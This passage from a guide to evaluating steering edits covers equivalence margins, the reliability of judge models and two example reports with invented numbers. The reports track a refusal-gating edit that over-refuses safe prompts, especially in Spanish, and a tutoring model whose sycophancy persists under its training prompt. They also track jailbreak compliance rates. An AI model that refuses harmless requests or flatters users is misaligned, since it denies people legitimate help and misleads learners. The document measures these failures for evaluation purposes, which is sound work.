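To claim that an edit did no damage, the developer should choose the largest acceptable loss in advance and check that the whole confidence interval stays within it. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test would rarely find one. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the measured loss is 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a gain of 1.1 to a loss of 2.1. The difference isn't significant, but the interval extends past the limit, so the developer can't conclude that the loss is acceptable. The pretraining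 study mentioned above used this kind of equivalence test, with a margin of 3 percentage points, to show that inoculation worked about as well on three different models.

Testing many behaviours can produce false positives. If an edit leaves 60 behaviours unaffected, about three will still seem to have changed by chance at a 5% significance level. The developer can use a stricter level or retest those few on new prompts.

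### Checking the judge

Language models score many of these tests, so changing the judge can change the result. Grant and colleagues found comparisons between models more reliable than the scores themselves. Five judge set-ups ranked the trained models almost identically, with rank correlations from 0.968 to 1. But in a larger comparison, two judges' average scores for one model differed by 31.9 points. A rule such as "the evil score must be below 50" therefore means little unless it is tied to a specific judge.

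Judges agreed less about coherence. One scored 3.8% of the answers in the evil experiments below 50 for coherence, and another scored 9.1% below 50. Coherence scores from papers that used different judges can't be compared.

Grant and colleagues also used random scores to avoid overstating the agreement between two judges. When they recalculated 3,142 published numbers with a second judge's scores, many stayed the same. But 1,849 also stayed the same with random scores, because they either didn't depend on a judge or used judgements that nobody had rescored. Their stability was therefore no evidence that the judges agreed. Of the 97 remaining results that concerned a difference, a correlation or a choice of setting, 91 kept their sign or value with the second judge.

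People should check a sample too. Bosco and Srinivasan had two raters independently label 300 answers. The raters saw only the request and the answer, not which system had produced it, so their expectations about steering couldn't affect the labels. The sample should include answers produced with and without the edit, because the edit may change the style in a way that misleads the judge.

### An example report

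The two example reports below use invented numbers. In both, the developer set the limits before testing, and the worse end of the 95% interval has to meet them.

The first edit adds a refusal vector when a probe flags a prompt as harmful. Each test uses between 500 and 2,000 independent prompts. All figures are percentages, and the changes are in percentage points:

| Test | Unsteered | Gated | Change (95% interval) | Limit on change | Result |
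|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New harmful requests refused | 60.0 | 88.0 | +28.0 (+25.1 to +30.9) | at least +20 | Pass |
| 2. Safe prompts that sound dangerous refused | 6.0 | 9.0 | +3.0 (+1.9 to +4.1) | at most +5 | Pass |
| 3. General knowledge accuracy | 70.0 | 69.7 | −0.3 (−0.8 to +0.2) | no lower than −1 | Pass |
| 4. Sycophantic answers | 20.0 | 21.0 | +1.0 (−0.4 to +2.4) | at most +3 | Pass |
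| 5. Test 2 repeated in Spanish | 7.0 | 15.0 | +8.0 (+6.2 to +9.8) | at most +5 | Fail |
| 6. Jailbroken requests answered | 35.0 | 22.0 | −13.0 (−15.3 to −10.7) | at most 0 | Pass |

A random gate with the same firing rate raised refusals by 15 points in test 1 and 29 points in test 2, so the probe is better than chance at selecting which requests to steer. But the edit can't be used for Spanish speakers yet. The developer should set a separate, stricter threshold for Spanish and then repeat tests 1, 2 and 6 in Spanish, because a stricter threshold will also miss more harmful requests.

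The second edit adds a sycophancy vector while a model learns to tutor students in mathematics. The last model's scores are averages over five training runs, with 95% intervals that reflect the variation between runs:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned without vector | Fine-tuned with vector | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sycophancy score | 20 | 75 | 30 ± 6 | at most 40 | Pass |
| 1. Corrects a student's wrong answer | 70% | 40% | 66% ± 4 | at least 60% | Pass |
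| 2. Agrees with a student's right answer | 96% | 98% | 94% ± 2 | at least 90% | Pass |
| 3. General knowledge accuracy | 70.0% | 69.5% | 69.4% ± 0.6 | at least 68.5% | Pass |
| 3. Score on the tutoring task | 40% | 80% | 74% ± 3 | at least 70% | Pass |
| 4. Refuses harmful requests | 90% | 84% | 89% ± 2 | at least 85% | Pass |
| 5. Sycophancy score, training system prompt | 22 | 80 | 58 ± 12 | at most 40 | Fail |
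| 6. Answers jailbroken requests | 30% | 38% | 33% ± 3 | at most 35% | Not shown |

A random vector of the same length left the sycophancy score at 73, so the real vector's effect depends on its direction. In test 5, much of the sycophancy remains under the training prompt. This is a serious failure for a tutor that will run with a similar prompt, and the developer would need to retrain the model with a different vector, coefficient or dataset. In test 6, the average meets the limit but the interval extends to 36%, so the developer needs more training runs before deciding.
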